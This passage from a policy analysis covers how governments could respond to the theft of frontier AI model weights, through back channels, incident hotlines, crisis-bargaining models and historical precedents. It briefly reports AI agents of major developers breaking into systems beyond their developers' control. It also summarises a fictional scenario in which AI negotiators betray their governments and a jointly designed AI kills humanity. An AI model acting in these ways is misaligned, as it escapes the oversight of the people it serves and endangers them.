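The two presidents did not agree on a penalty either. Obama said at their joint press conference that the United States would use sanctions and its other tools against hackers "either retrospectively or prospectively", according to the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). That left sanctions possible, but China could not know which violations would lead to them or how severe they would be. When the United States penalized China with broad tariffs in 2018, hacking was only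 one of several complaints behind them, so China could not have ended the tariffs just by stopping the hacking.

The promise also applied only to future thefts. China did not agree to delete what its hackers had already taken, pay for it or stop its companies from using it. A Chinese firm that held Westinghouse's pipe designs could keep using them without breaching the agreement. If China stole a frontier model and then signed the same promise, it could run the copy for as long as the model remained useful without breaking that promise.

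## How would back-channel talks work?

Back-channel talks are private talks between governments that either side can deny. After a weight theft, the victim state could use them to tell the other government what it knows and ask it to limit its use of the copy. The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking began similarly, with Susan Rice's warning in Beijing, although a leak about sanctions soon added public pressure.

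### Who can carry the message

A leader's personal envoy has the widest authority. Speaking for the president, an envoy can offer to postpone sanctions or tariffs in return for restraint with the model, which no single ministry could do. Between Washington and Beijing, the obvious pair is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who already lead the trade talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) notes that the Treasury has not traditionally played a large part in AI policy and that Bessent's staff is small. He Lifeng does not command China's spies, so a promise about a stolen model would need Xi Jinping's approval. Both men would also be tempted to treat the theft as one more item in a trade bargain.

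Intelligence services can show each other secret evidence and are used to meeting quietly. In November 2021 the CIA's director, William Burns, travelled to Moscow and told Russian leaders that the United States knew they were preparing to invade Ukraine, but they still invaded three months later. A spy agency can make promises about its own operations, such as where it will run a model, but it can't lift sanctions. The agency on the other side may also be the one that stole the weights, which would give it a strong reason to mislead its own leaders about what it did.

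An embassy can deliver a message the same day and leave no doubt that it is official. But ambassadors work from instructions and have to refer any counter-offer to their government. American diplomats in Beijing deal mostly with the foreign ministry, which has no power over the Ministry of State Security or the army.

Unofficial meetings bring together academics, retired officials and company researchers, none of whom can commit a government to anything. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva the year before. A group like this could work out in advance what "securing" a dangerous model should mean in practice, and governments could then adopt its answer. These meetings would be a poor place to raise an actual theft, because most participants could not see the evidence.

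### A private approach, step by step

The victim state has to remove the intruders from the laboratory's network before it sends an envoy, since the envoy's approach will reveal that they have been discovered. It also has to decide how much evidence to show. The accused government needs far less proof than the public would, because it can ask its own services whether they took the model. The envoy could give the date of the theft, the unit responsible and a few details from the laboratory's logs, none of which would expose a spy. The envoy should say nothing about where the copy is now, because that information probably comes from a source the victim still needs.

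The evidence must still be specific enough for a leader to question his own officials, who may not have told him about the operation. If the complaint is vague, the responsible agency could deny everything to its own government as well.

The first requests should be ones that the other government can meet without confessing:

- **Secure the copy.** Keep it on a few well-guarded machines, so that criminals or a third country cannot steal it in turn.
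- **Do not pass it on.** Keep it from companies, allies and other agencies, and do not publish it.
- **Do not connect it to critical systems.** Keep it away from power grids, weapons and nuclear command, where a mistake could kill people.

An envoy can present all three as precautions that any state holding such a model should take. They also serve the thief's interests, because a gang that obtained the model could attack Chinese banks as easily as American ones. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent has already suggested that the two governments discuss how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from non-state actors. A demand to delete the model can wait, because the victim could not tell whether the other side had complied.

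In return, the victim can offer to stay silent about the theft, which is the smallest concession. It can also hold back sanctions or indictments that it has prepared, or share information about how the model misbehaves. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own models in 2026 showed that even a developer can lose control of its agents, and a thief would know the model less well. Warnings about misbehavior would make an accident less likely, but they would also help the thief use the copy. Loosening chip controls would be a worse offer, because it would reward the theft and let the thief run more copies.

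The victim also needs to set a deadline, because the stolen copy could lose much of its value during several rounds of messages. An envoy might ask for a first reply within a week and a visible step within a month, such as a meeting of technical experts. The government should decide before the envoy leaves what it will do if the other state misses the deadline, whether or not the envoy states the threat.

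### Libya's secret talks

Secret talks over stolen technology led Libya to disarm. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch contractor, copied the European company Urenco's designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He used them to build up Pakistan's nuclear programme and later sold the technology abroad, including to Libya.

In March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, the Libyan intelligence chief Musa Kusa approached MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and offered to discuss Libya's banned weapons. MI6 and the CIA kept the talks secret for nine months. In early October, Western authorities stopped the BBC China, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. British and American experts first visited Libyan weapons sites later that month. According to the journalist Judith Miller, American officials gave the Libyans a recording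 of their nuclear chief talking to A. Q. Khan.

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. In January 2004 an American aircraft carried about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents to Tennessee, and in March a ship took more than 1,000 tonnes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked what remained. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions on Libya that year.

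Bush administration officials credited the war in Iraq and the seizure of the ship. Flynt Leverett, who had worked on Libya at the White House, argued in 2004 that the offer to lift sanctions was decisive. The order of events suggests that both the pressure and the offer mattered, because Libya opened the talks before the seizure but let the experts in only afterward.

Libya is an imperfect precedent for stolen weights because it had bought its nuclear technology from the thief. Pakistan, whose programme began with the stolen designs, kept its centrifuges and bombs. The removal also dealt better with Libya's machines than with the information. In 2008 the IAEA reported that much of the network's sensitive information had existed in electronic form, and investigators had found weapon designs on computers in Switzerland. Stolen weights would pose the same problem because they are also files.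 The case is most useful as a guide to handling a smaller state that has received a copy and wants something the victim can give.

### The Geneva meeting on Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a China-linked hacking group that hid in the networks of American ports, water utilities and other infrastructure. American agencies believe the group was preparing to disrupt this infrastructure in a crisis. Beijing denied involvement and blamed criminals.

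In December 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva. The Wall Street Journal reported four months later that Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's foreign ministry, had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. He did not say outright that China was responsible, but the Americans present took his remarks as an indirect acknowledgement and a warning over Taiwan. Partly because they doubted that Xi knew the full extent of the intrusions, the Americans had told the Chinese side that hiding in civilian infrastructure was dangerous and could look like an act of war. The Chinese embassy responded to the report by accusing Washington of using cybersecurity to smear China.

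The meeting gave Washington a clearer idea of China's motive, which Beijing's public denials had hidden, but it produced no known promise to leave the networks. Libya's intelligence chief had spoken for a ruler who wanted an end to sanctions, which the Americans and British could offer. Wang came from a ministry that does not control the hackers, and he was dealing with an administration that had weeks left in office. The Americans apparently offered nothing that China wanted as much as its foothold in those networks. China would probably also value a frontier model highly, so a complaint without an offer might again bring a hint but no change in behaviour.

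### Official talks on AI since 2024

Washington and Beijing also have an official forum where they could raise a theft, though it is new and has few rules. They held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. The delegations issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

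The Geneva talks lapsed after Donald Trump took office. Asia Society blames the choice of generalist diplomats to run them, who had neither technical expertise nor authority over frontier models. But the change of president alone may explain the lapse, because Trump's first administration had also replaced Obama's cybercrime dialogue.

Trump and Xi took up the idea again in Beijing in May 2026. China announced a new AI dialogue as a result, but Washington had issued no matching statement by June. On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The governments announced an agreement after Xi's visit to Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation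 On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

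"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, so the two names describe the same subject. The White House said Xi had agreed to the term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept the old term. More importantly, neither text defines an incident or names the office that would answer a call.

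China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and He Lifeng would lead the dialogue under the existing trade consultations and had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both men can reach their presidents. But because the dialogue is part of the trade consultations, a collapse in the trade talks could end it. The governments agreed at the same summit to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

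In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and confirmed that they had agreed on a direct line for serious incidents (remarks reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He gave no starting date or explanation of how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

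Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Xinhua, China's state news agency, said more generally that Xi wanted to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts. After the meeting, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore the notification system, which is weaker than the September announcement.

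The presidents also avoided at least one espionage dispute. US security services suspected a Chinese woman of spying, an accusation that Beijing called groundless. Bessent said the subject did not come up in the meeting, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariff cuts and the trade truce, which now runs until 10 January 2027, will take up time they could spend on AI. If Washington discovered a weight theft before then, the summit would be an early chance to raise it privately with Xi. It would also give American officials a reason to postpone the matter, as they reportedly did over Salt Typhoon.

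### Would a stolen model count as an incident?

As of early December 2026, neither government had publicly said whether the incident channel covers stolen models or who would answer it. The investor Stephen Wu raised both questions before the Shenzhen meeting, in comments published in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In September, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

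Washington's original proposal covered incidents that threaten national security, which could include a theft. The examples that officials and experts give are narrower, and a state could steal weights without causing any of the incidents they describe. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* described warnings about rogue systems and about automated actions that the other side might mistake for an attack. The consultant Paul Triolo expected notifications when an AI agent broke into websites in either country, and Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson included deliberate attacks that use AI (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes all three).

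China might also resist a broad definition. Its state broadcaster called for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition" in a commentary that many observers read as setting out Beijing's terms before the September talks, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Chinese officials could treat a complaint about a stolen model as a matter of technological competition. American officials could answer that a model too dangerous to release because of its hacking ability is a security threat no matter who has it.

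The channel would suit some consequences of a theft better than the theft itself. A government that accidentally lost control of a stolen model would have reason to warn others, and it could describe the danger without explaining where the model came from. The victim could ask about an attack that seemed to come from its own model. Either call would need someone who understands the technology and can reach a decision-maker. According to VOA, Triolo thinks the channel needs technical staff and that both countries must first require AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. If American companies do not report thefts, Washington may not know of any to raise.

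Earlier crisis lines have a mixed record. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Center for American Progress acknowledges this record but still recommends an "AI red phone" because the technology is developing so fast. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Routine calls about minor accidents would at least show each side whether the other answers.

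### Objections to secret talks

Secret talks may become public. The press reported the Volt Typhoon meeting four months after it happened, and the company that lost the weights may have to disclose the theft. American securities rules give a listed company four business days to report a cyber incident once it decides that the incident matters to investors. The attorney general can delay the report on national security grounds, usually for no more than 120 days in total. A leak can push the accused leader into a public denial that he then has to defend, but it can also help, as the report of planned sanctions did in 2015. Supporters of private talks can argue that even a month of secrecy may be enough to obtain the first precautions.

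The other government may deny the theft. Its denial matters less in private, and it can still order its services to guard the copy. The victim will have difficulty telling whether the other government has quietly complied, at least until the copy turns up somewhere else.

Delay is a more serious problem, because the thief can use the model throughout the talks. Libya took nine months from its first approach to its announcement, which is longer than China's estimated lag behind the American leaders in AI. Defenders of talks can reply that public pressure is also slow and doesn't switch off the stolen copy either. Meanwhile, the victim can use its own copy to find and fix the software flaws that the thief is likely to exploit. That reply holds only if the government makes the fixes and keeps to its deadline.

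Back channels also exclude people with a stake in the result. Hackers could use a stolen American model to attack Japanese or German networks, and allies that learned of the theft from the news would be less willing to support penalties later. The Center for American Progress assumes that Washington would consult allies before considering joint AI testing or regulation with Beijing, and a deal over stolen weights would affect those allies at least as much. In the Libyan case, two governments ran the talks and told the IAEA only at the end. A small group is more likely to keep the secret, so the victim might tell only the allies most exposed to attack.

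Legislators have a similar complaint, particularly in a Congress that has spent 2026 asking companies about attempts to steal their weights. American law requires the president to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of significant intelligence matters, and the administration could brief their leaders in secret. It would generally have to send Congress the text of any important agreement from the talks, even a non-binding one. Legislators could then object, but probably only after the envoys had made the deal.

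## When should a government go public, and when should it stay quiet?

Political scientists have studied a similar choice in military crises, where a leader can threaten an opponent publicly or privately. In their models, opponents find public threats easier to believe but private ones easier to give in to. A government responding to the theft of an AI model's weights from one of its country's labs has to weigh these two advantages while the stolen copy is already in use.

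### Why public threats can be more believable

A leader who threatens another state in public and then backs down may lose support at home. Political scientists call this loss an audience cost. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a public crisis in which two leaders choose at every moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. Whoever backs down suffers an audience cost, which grows as the confrontation goes on. A leader who is bluffing therefore has reason to back down early, and one who keeps going is probably not bluffing.

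In Fearon's model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Visible differences in military strength have no direct effect once the crisis has begun. Fearon expected democracies to have stronger domestic audiences, which should make their threats easier to believe. By this reasoning, China should take an American threat of sanctions over a stolen model more seriously if the president makes it on television than in a private letter.

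The argument depends on an audience that can tell whether the leader has backed down. Voters can't see whether a stolen model is still running in a Chinese intelligence facility the way they can see whether troops crossed a border, so a president could falsely claim success. The threat also has to be specific. Bessent's remark that sanctions over distillation would be "on the table" didn't commit the government to imposing them, so it could choose not to without much political damage.

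Audience costs may also be rare. Researchers looking for them in crises since 1945 found hardly any, partly because leaders avoid threats that would commit them to act. Voters seemed to care more about the policy than about whether a leader had kept his word, and authoritarian governments did not interpret democratic threats as the theory assumes. Some American allies have stopped taking President Trump's words at face value, according to The Jerusalem Post. After he threatened to annihilate Iran, British, French and German officials drafted a harsh joint statement but withheld it because they decided he was blustering. Beijing may judge him differently, but he would probably need to do more than make a speech to convince it that he was serious.

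Public commitments can also trap both sides. *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* models leaders who make them to gain leverage, even though neither side is uncertain about the other. If both do so, war becomes possible. After a weight theft, a deadlock is more likely than a war. Washington might publicly demand that China delete the model while Beijing publicly denies having it. Neither could then easily accept a compromise over how China guards the copy.

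### Why private threats can still work

A leader who receives a threat also has an audience, and giving in publicly may hurt him more than meeting the demand itself. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) adds this second audience to the model. A private threat is less credible because the leader making it can back down without embarrassment, but the leader receiving it can also give in without embarrassment. Kurizaki found that a private threat of limited credibility can be as effective as a fully credible public one.

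His example is the dispute over the border between Alaska and Canada, which went before a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and a British judge in 1903. President Theodore Roosevelt let British ministers know privately that if the tribunal failed, he would have the line drawn as he wanted. The British judge sided with the Americans on most points, and the British government could present the result as a legal decision. Secrecy protected the British government better than it protected Canada, where people were furious at losing territory in what they saw as a deal between London and Washington.

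Private threats can also show how serious a government is. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* argues that a threat is informative because it may damage relations on other matters, a risk a government would not take if it cared little about the dispute. By this logic, a private American warning over stolen weights would be more credible during trade talks that Washington wanted to succeed.

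Katagiri and Min analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. They found that private Soviet statements affected the White House's view of Soviet resolve more than public ones, which could get lost among a great deal of other talk. Material actions had more effect than either. The study covers one crisis and mainly one government's perceptions, but it suggests that an envoy should arrive with sanctions already drafted.

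Kurizaki's argument fits a stolen model well in one respect, because Xi Jinping could order his services to guard the copy without anyone outside a small circle noticing, whereas yielding publicly would contradict years of Chinese denials. But unlike Roosevelt, who could see where the border ended up, an American president could not see whether Xi had ordered the precautions he promised, so the envoy's demands should include a step the president could see.

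### When blaming an attacker is a mistake

An accusation can hurt the accuser if no penalty follows. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models this as a two-player game. The attacker decides whether to attack, and the victim then decides whether to blame the attacker publicly. The attacker is "vulnerable" if blame would harm it. The victim is "knowledgeable" if it can attribute the attack convincingly and knows whether the attacker is vulnerable.

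A knowledgeable victim should always blame a vulnerable attacker. If the attacker is not vulnerable, the victim should blame it only if doing nothing would cause the victim more harm than an accusation that achieves nothing. Doing nothing can anger the public, while an accusation that achieves nothing may lead to retaliation or a reputation for weakness.

A victim that doesn't know whether blame would hurt the attacker should accuse only if the probability that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds (C − n)/(g + C). C is the loss from accusing an attacker that isn't vulnerable, n is the loss from staying silent, and g is the gain from accusing a vulnerable attacker. C is at least as large as c, because an accusation with little evidence does more damage to the accuser's reputation. If, for example, C is 30, n is 10 and g is 20, the victim should accuse when it thinks the probability is above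 40 per cent. If a leak causes an outcry and raises n to 20, the threshold falls to 20 per cent.

Edwards and colleagues used the model to explain why Japan did not directly accuse China of halting rare-earth exports to force the release of a fishing captain. Japan knew China was responsible but had no good way to punish it. They also cited the American decision to blame Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee in 2016. Public pressure had made staying silent more damaging, even though President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would work.

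In the model, an attacker that blame cannot hurt always attacks, however good attribution becomes. The victim can deter a vulnerable attacker only by reducing what it gains from the attack or increasing what it loses when blamed. For stolen weights, some actors within a country are probably more vulnerable than others, since penalties hurt companies such as Alibaba more than they hurt spies. Under the model, that favours threatening penalties against any company that receives the weights.

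Two of the model's assumptions fit a weight theft poorly. In the model, the victim's loss is complete once the attack has happened, but the harm from stolen weights depends partly on what the thief does next. The model also doesn't let the victim complain privately. The assumption that staying silent hurts the victim fits better, but the damage stays small while few people know about the theft. If Congress learned that the administration had concealed a theft, the damage could grow within a day.

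### A worked comparison

A simple calculation can combine these arguments. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones, and the units are arbitrary.

Value of going public = pB − s − e + d

Value of staying quiet = qB − rh

- B is the value of a limit on how the other state uses the copy, set at 100.
- p is the chance of winning that limit through public pressure, 0.2.
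- q is the chance of winning it through private talks, 0.35.
- s is the cost of intelligence sources lost by publishing evidence, 10.
- e is the cost of escalation, such as Chinese retaliation, 15.
- d is the benefit of deterring other thieves, 20.
- r is the risk that the private talks leak, 0.5.
- h is the harm if they do, 20.

Going public is worth 20 − 10 − 15 + 20 = 15. Staying quiet is worth 35 − 10 = 25, so the victim should stay quiet. The table shows how much each number would have to change, with the others held fixed, for going public to become the better choice.

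| Number | Starting value | Public action wins if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence of other thieves (d) | 20 | Above 30 |
| Chance of success in public (p) | 0.2 | Above 0.3 |
| Chance of success in private (q) | 0.35 | Below 0.25 |
| Sources and escalation together (s + e) | 25 | Below 15 |
| Harm from a leak (h) | 20 | Above 40 |
| Risk of a leak (r) | 0.5 | Never: a certain leak only makes the two equal |
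| Value of the limit (B) | 100 | Below about 33 |

The probabilities p and q are the hardest numbers to estimate, and a change of 0.1 in either is enough to make the two options equal. An official who wanted a particular answer could easily get it by adjusting them, so people who favour neither option should estimate them.

Deterrence is the strongest reason to go public, because other potential thieves learn nothing from a private deal. But past cases give little reason to set d high when a government only makes an accusation. Public American accusations after the SolarWinds and Exchange breaches did not visibly stop Russian or Chinese hacking. A d above 30 would probably require penalties that other governments could see and would want to avoid, and those penalties would also raise e.

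The value of the limit falls as the copy ages. If a stolen model gave China a seven-month lead and the value of limiting it declined steadily to zero over that time, B would drop below 33 after a little under five months. Public action would then be the better choice, mostly because there would be less left to negotiate over. The value would fall more slowly if hackers had used the model to gain lasting access to foreign networks.

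The formula for staying quiet also leaves out the sources a government could lose when its envoy shows evidence. If that loss lowered the private option's score by 10 points, to 15, the option would lose its advantage. This is another reason for the envoy to rely on the laboratory's logs.

### The Farewell dossier

A government can also tell the thief nothing and use what it knows. The United States and its allies did this in the early 1980s against a Soviet campaign to steal Western technology. Gus Weiss, who worked on the operation as a member of the White House's National Security Council staff, described it in *Duping the Soviets*.

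The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, ran the campaign through a branch called Line X. Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated what Line X had stolen, offered his services to French intelligence, which gave him the code name Farewell. Oleson (2024), in *Farewell Dossier*, writes that a member of France's counterespionage service had earlier helped Vetrov hide an incident from Soviet officials in Paris. Vetrov supplied about 4,000 documents, which named more than 200 Line X officers and showed that the unit had obtained between two-thirds and three-quarters of what Moscow had asked for.

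President Mitterrand told President Reagan about the source in July 1981. The documents also listed what the Soviets still wanted. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to the CIA's director, William Casey, that the United States let Line X obtain altered versions of those items that would look genuine but fail later. He thought the plan would work even if Moscow discovered it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything else they had stolen.

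According to Weiss, altered chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, and defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory. No public evidence has confirmed William Safire's claim, in a column carried by Taipei Times (2004), that the CIA's sabotage caused a huge explosion in Siberia. Weiss's account mentions the turbines but no explosion, and a retired KGB officer from the region denied the story. Even the smaller claims depend heavily on Weiss, who was describing the success of his own idea.

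The CIA then briefed NATO governments. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983, and Weiss wrote that the briefings led to the expulsion or exposure of about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. By then the French had lost contact with Vetrov. Soviet authorities had arrested him in early 1982 over a stabbing, and they later discovered his spying and executed him. The expulsions could have put Vetrov in more danger, but the West no longer had a working source to lose, so s in the worked comparison had fallen close to zero.

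A victim of weight theft would have less time to act than the West had in the Farewell case. Line X stole thousands of separate items, so letting the thefts continue for a while did relatively little harm. A single theft of weights could eliminate most of a laboratory's lead at once. The 21 months between Mitterrand's disclosure and the French expulsions are about three times China's estimated lag behind the leading American laboratories.

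Sabotage would also be difficult, because the victim cannot alter a copy that has already been stolen. The victim could leave a flawed model for intruders who came back, and China already has reason to fear hidden instructions in American models. But a sabotaged model could hurt bystanders if the thief connected it to a hospital or a power grid, and paying customers might begin to doubt the models they use. Western governments set a more useful precedent when they used the quiet period to identify a large part of the network before they acted. After a weight theft, a government could use a few weeks of silence to find out which agencies and companies had received the copy.

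### A private deadline, then joint attribution

The victim can begin privately and go public if the talks fail. This sequence is worth the value of staying quiet plus (1 − q) times the value of going public later. If going public were still worth 15 after the talks, the sequence would be worth 25 + 0.65 × 15, or about 35. On a more cautious estimate, the delay and the other government's refusal might reduce B to 80 and p to 0.1. Going public would then be worth only 3 and the sequence about 27, which is still slightly better than staying quiet even if the talks fail. This calculation ignores the chance that a leak forces the government to speak first.

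The same calculation shows when a deadline is a bluff. If p fell to 0.05 with B at 80, going public after the deadline would be worth −1, and the other government could work that out. The victim can make the threat more believable by reducing beforehand what it would lose by going public. It might find evidence it can safely publish, or arrange other suppliers for minerals that China could withhold.

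The victim's promise to stay quiet also has to depend on the other government's compliance. If that government expects a public accusation whatever it does, it has little reason to cooperate. The victim should therefore tell it which step would keep the matter private and for how long. The arrangement would end if there were a new theft or if the stolen weights turned up at a company.

It helps if envoys start the talks and the two leaders wait until the envoys have agreed on something. Katagiri and Min argued that talks that begin between leaders are less likely to stay private and more likely to turn into posturing.

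Governments can also go public first and negotiate afterwards, as the United States did when it indicted five Chinese officers before negotiating the 2015 agreement. The agreement came 16 months after the indictment, which would be far too long to wait when a model has been stolen. Going public should still come first if hackers are already using the copy against other countries, because governments and companies there need a warning to protect themselves. It also makes sense if a newspaper is about to publish the story, since a government that speaks first can choose which evidence to reveal.

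### Who else must be told, and when

A joint attribution takes weeks or months to prepare, so the victim has to brief some allies before it knows whether the private talks will succeed. The timetable below is illustrative and assumes a one-month deadline.

| Time | Step | Who learns of the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Before the approach | Remove the intruders and draft penalties | The laboratory's leaders, a few officials, congressional intelligence leaders |
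| Week 1 | An envoy delivers the warning and deadline | The other state's leadership, two or three close allies |
| Weeks 2 to 4 | Negotiate, and let allies examine the evidence | Governments that may sign a joint statement |
| After a missed deadline | Publish the attribution and impose the penalties together | Other laboratories, companies at risk and the public |

Each government or company that learns of the theft makes a leak more likely. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of leaking it, the risk of a leak is 19 per cent with two and 47 per cent with six. This is a reason to wait until last to tell allies who are unlikely to sign. But an ally whose networks the stolen model threatens has a claim to an early warning, whether or not it will sign.

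Other laboratories and software companies need some information before the public does. A government can tell laboratories how the intruders got in, and tell software companies which flaws the model is likely to find, without revealing that anyone stole weights. Waiting until the deadline would leave both exposed for a month. The warnings may still lead recipients to guess what happened, so the theft will probably be harder to keep secret after the government sends them.

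American law also affects the timetable. If the administration wanted to sabotage the copy or run a deception that went beyond ordinary counterintelligence, it would probably need a written presidential finding authorizing covert action. The president would normally have to report the finding to the intelligence committees before the operation began. In extraordinary circumstances, he could limit the report to eight people: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior members of the two committees. An early briefing would also limit the damage from staying quiet if the theft later became public, because the administration could show that it had not hidden the matter from Congress.

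The victim government should tell the accused government about the announcement a few hours beforehand, through an embassy or the incident channel. That leaves the accused government little time to hide anything it has not already hidden during the month of talks. It also lets the victim explain which penalties are coming and what would end them before the accused government's officials have to answer reporters.

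## What do scenarios and exercises say about retaliation?

If the other government ignores both a private deadline and public penalties, the victim might consider attacking the stolen copy or the project that uses it. No public case shows what would happen next, so governments can draw only on a few written scenarios, some simulated crises and a debate about whether the threat of sabotage can restrain rival states.

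### A fictional theft

The best-known account of a weight theft is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a story that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month.

In the story, Chinese intelligence thinks it may be able to steal weights only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders decide to wait for a better model rather than take the current one, even though the better one may be out of reach by then. In February 2027 their spies steal Agent-2, a model that can triple the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. A monitoring program detects an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. Officials have no doubt that a state is responsible, though a real government would probably find attribution harder.

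In the AI 2027 scenario, the White House responds to the theft by adding military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the president authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. By then, 40 per cent of China's AI computing power is at one site beside a nuclear power station. The attacks do no serious immediate damage because China has cut the site off from outside networks and divided it internally. Both governments move forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious, while DeepCent hurries to get the stolen model running.

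The forecasters describe no protest, private warning or offer between the theft and the cyberattacks. The cyberattacks also seem unlikely to have achieved much, even if they had succeeded. Shutting down the whole site would have left 60 per cent of China's AI computing power elsewhere, where China could have stored another copy of the weights. A real thief could also copy the weights to other sites before the victim discovered the theft.

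In the scenario, tightening security takes longer than retaliating. In May the government is still arranging security clearances for OpenBrain's staff, and the company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners and people with suspect political views. The last spy keeps sending research secrets to Beijing until August, when wiretaps on employees expose the leak. America's allies know little about any of this until August, when Washington shares useful information with its closest intelligence partners to build goodwill for a possible conflict. By then the Pentagon is considering strikes on Chinese data centres.

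The story then splits into two endings, and each contains an arms-control deal. In one, American and Chinese AI systems negotiate for their governments and design a joint successor to keep the peace, but the successor later kills humanity. In the other, the United States slows down and builds safer models. AI systems again negotiate a treaty, and the Chinese system betrays its own government while doing so. Both deals come more than a year after the theft, when newer systems have replaced Agent-2, so neither limits the stolen model.

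One of the story's co-authors later said it had been a toss-up whether China would steal a second model. They decided against it because better security would make another theft slower and more expensive, and because China was only two or three months behind through 2027 and so had less to gain. A researcher who had commented on the draft disagreed and guessed that China would probably have stolen the full weights again. He had become less confident that limits on how fast data can leave a data centre would hold.

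The same author said the team had assumed that each side's sabotage would roughly cancel out the other's. They were unsure about this, and he thought the story could change considerably if attackers had the advantage. The team therefore chose to have American retaliation fail, and that choice gives no evidence of what governments would do or how well an attack would work. The AI Futures Project also warned that its forecasts became much less certain after 2026. One detail that has held up fairly well is OpenBrain's security, which the story put at SL3 by mid-2026, close to the reported level of OpenAI and Anthropic.

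### Few options afterwards

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) also describes a theft, but its scenario contains no retaliation. An American company has built a model that can make long-term plans and speed up AI research. The company intends to stop development for at least a few months until it has adequate safeguards. American intelligence has seen signs that a foreign state may be planning a cyberattack to get the weights. The state then steals them, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build stronger ones. It may lose control of these models, or keep control and use them to attack other countries.

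Wasil and colleagues concluded that the American government would have few options once the weights had been stolen, because nobody can recall them and a response might require coordination among everyone who holds them. Wasil and colleagues therefore argued that governments should focus mostly on prevention. A government could lock down the data centre, disrupt the other state's hackers before they act, or move the most dangerous research to a secure national laboratory. It could also diplomatically approach a state it suspects of planning a theft. The other state could heed an early warning with little loss, but its spies would learn that someone had noticed them.

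This conclusion depends less on the details of the story than the one in *AI 2027* does, because it follows from how easy it is to copy a file. But the researchers did not say what the coordination should involve. It would be harder with more holders, since two governments can negotiate but nobody could negotiate with every criminal who had downloaded a leaked model. A promise not to pass the copy on is therefore more urgent than a promise to delete it. The thief in this scenario also has a reason to talk, because it is running a model that the original developer considered unsafe to develop further.

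Some of their recommendations would also help a government after a theft. They proposed written emergency plans with agreed triggers, regular drills, and a way for countries to tell each other quickly about AI emergencies.

### RAND's simulated crises

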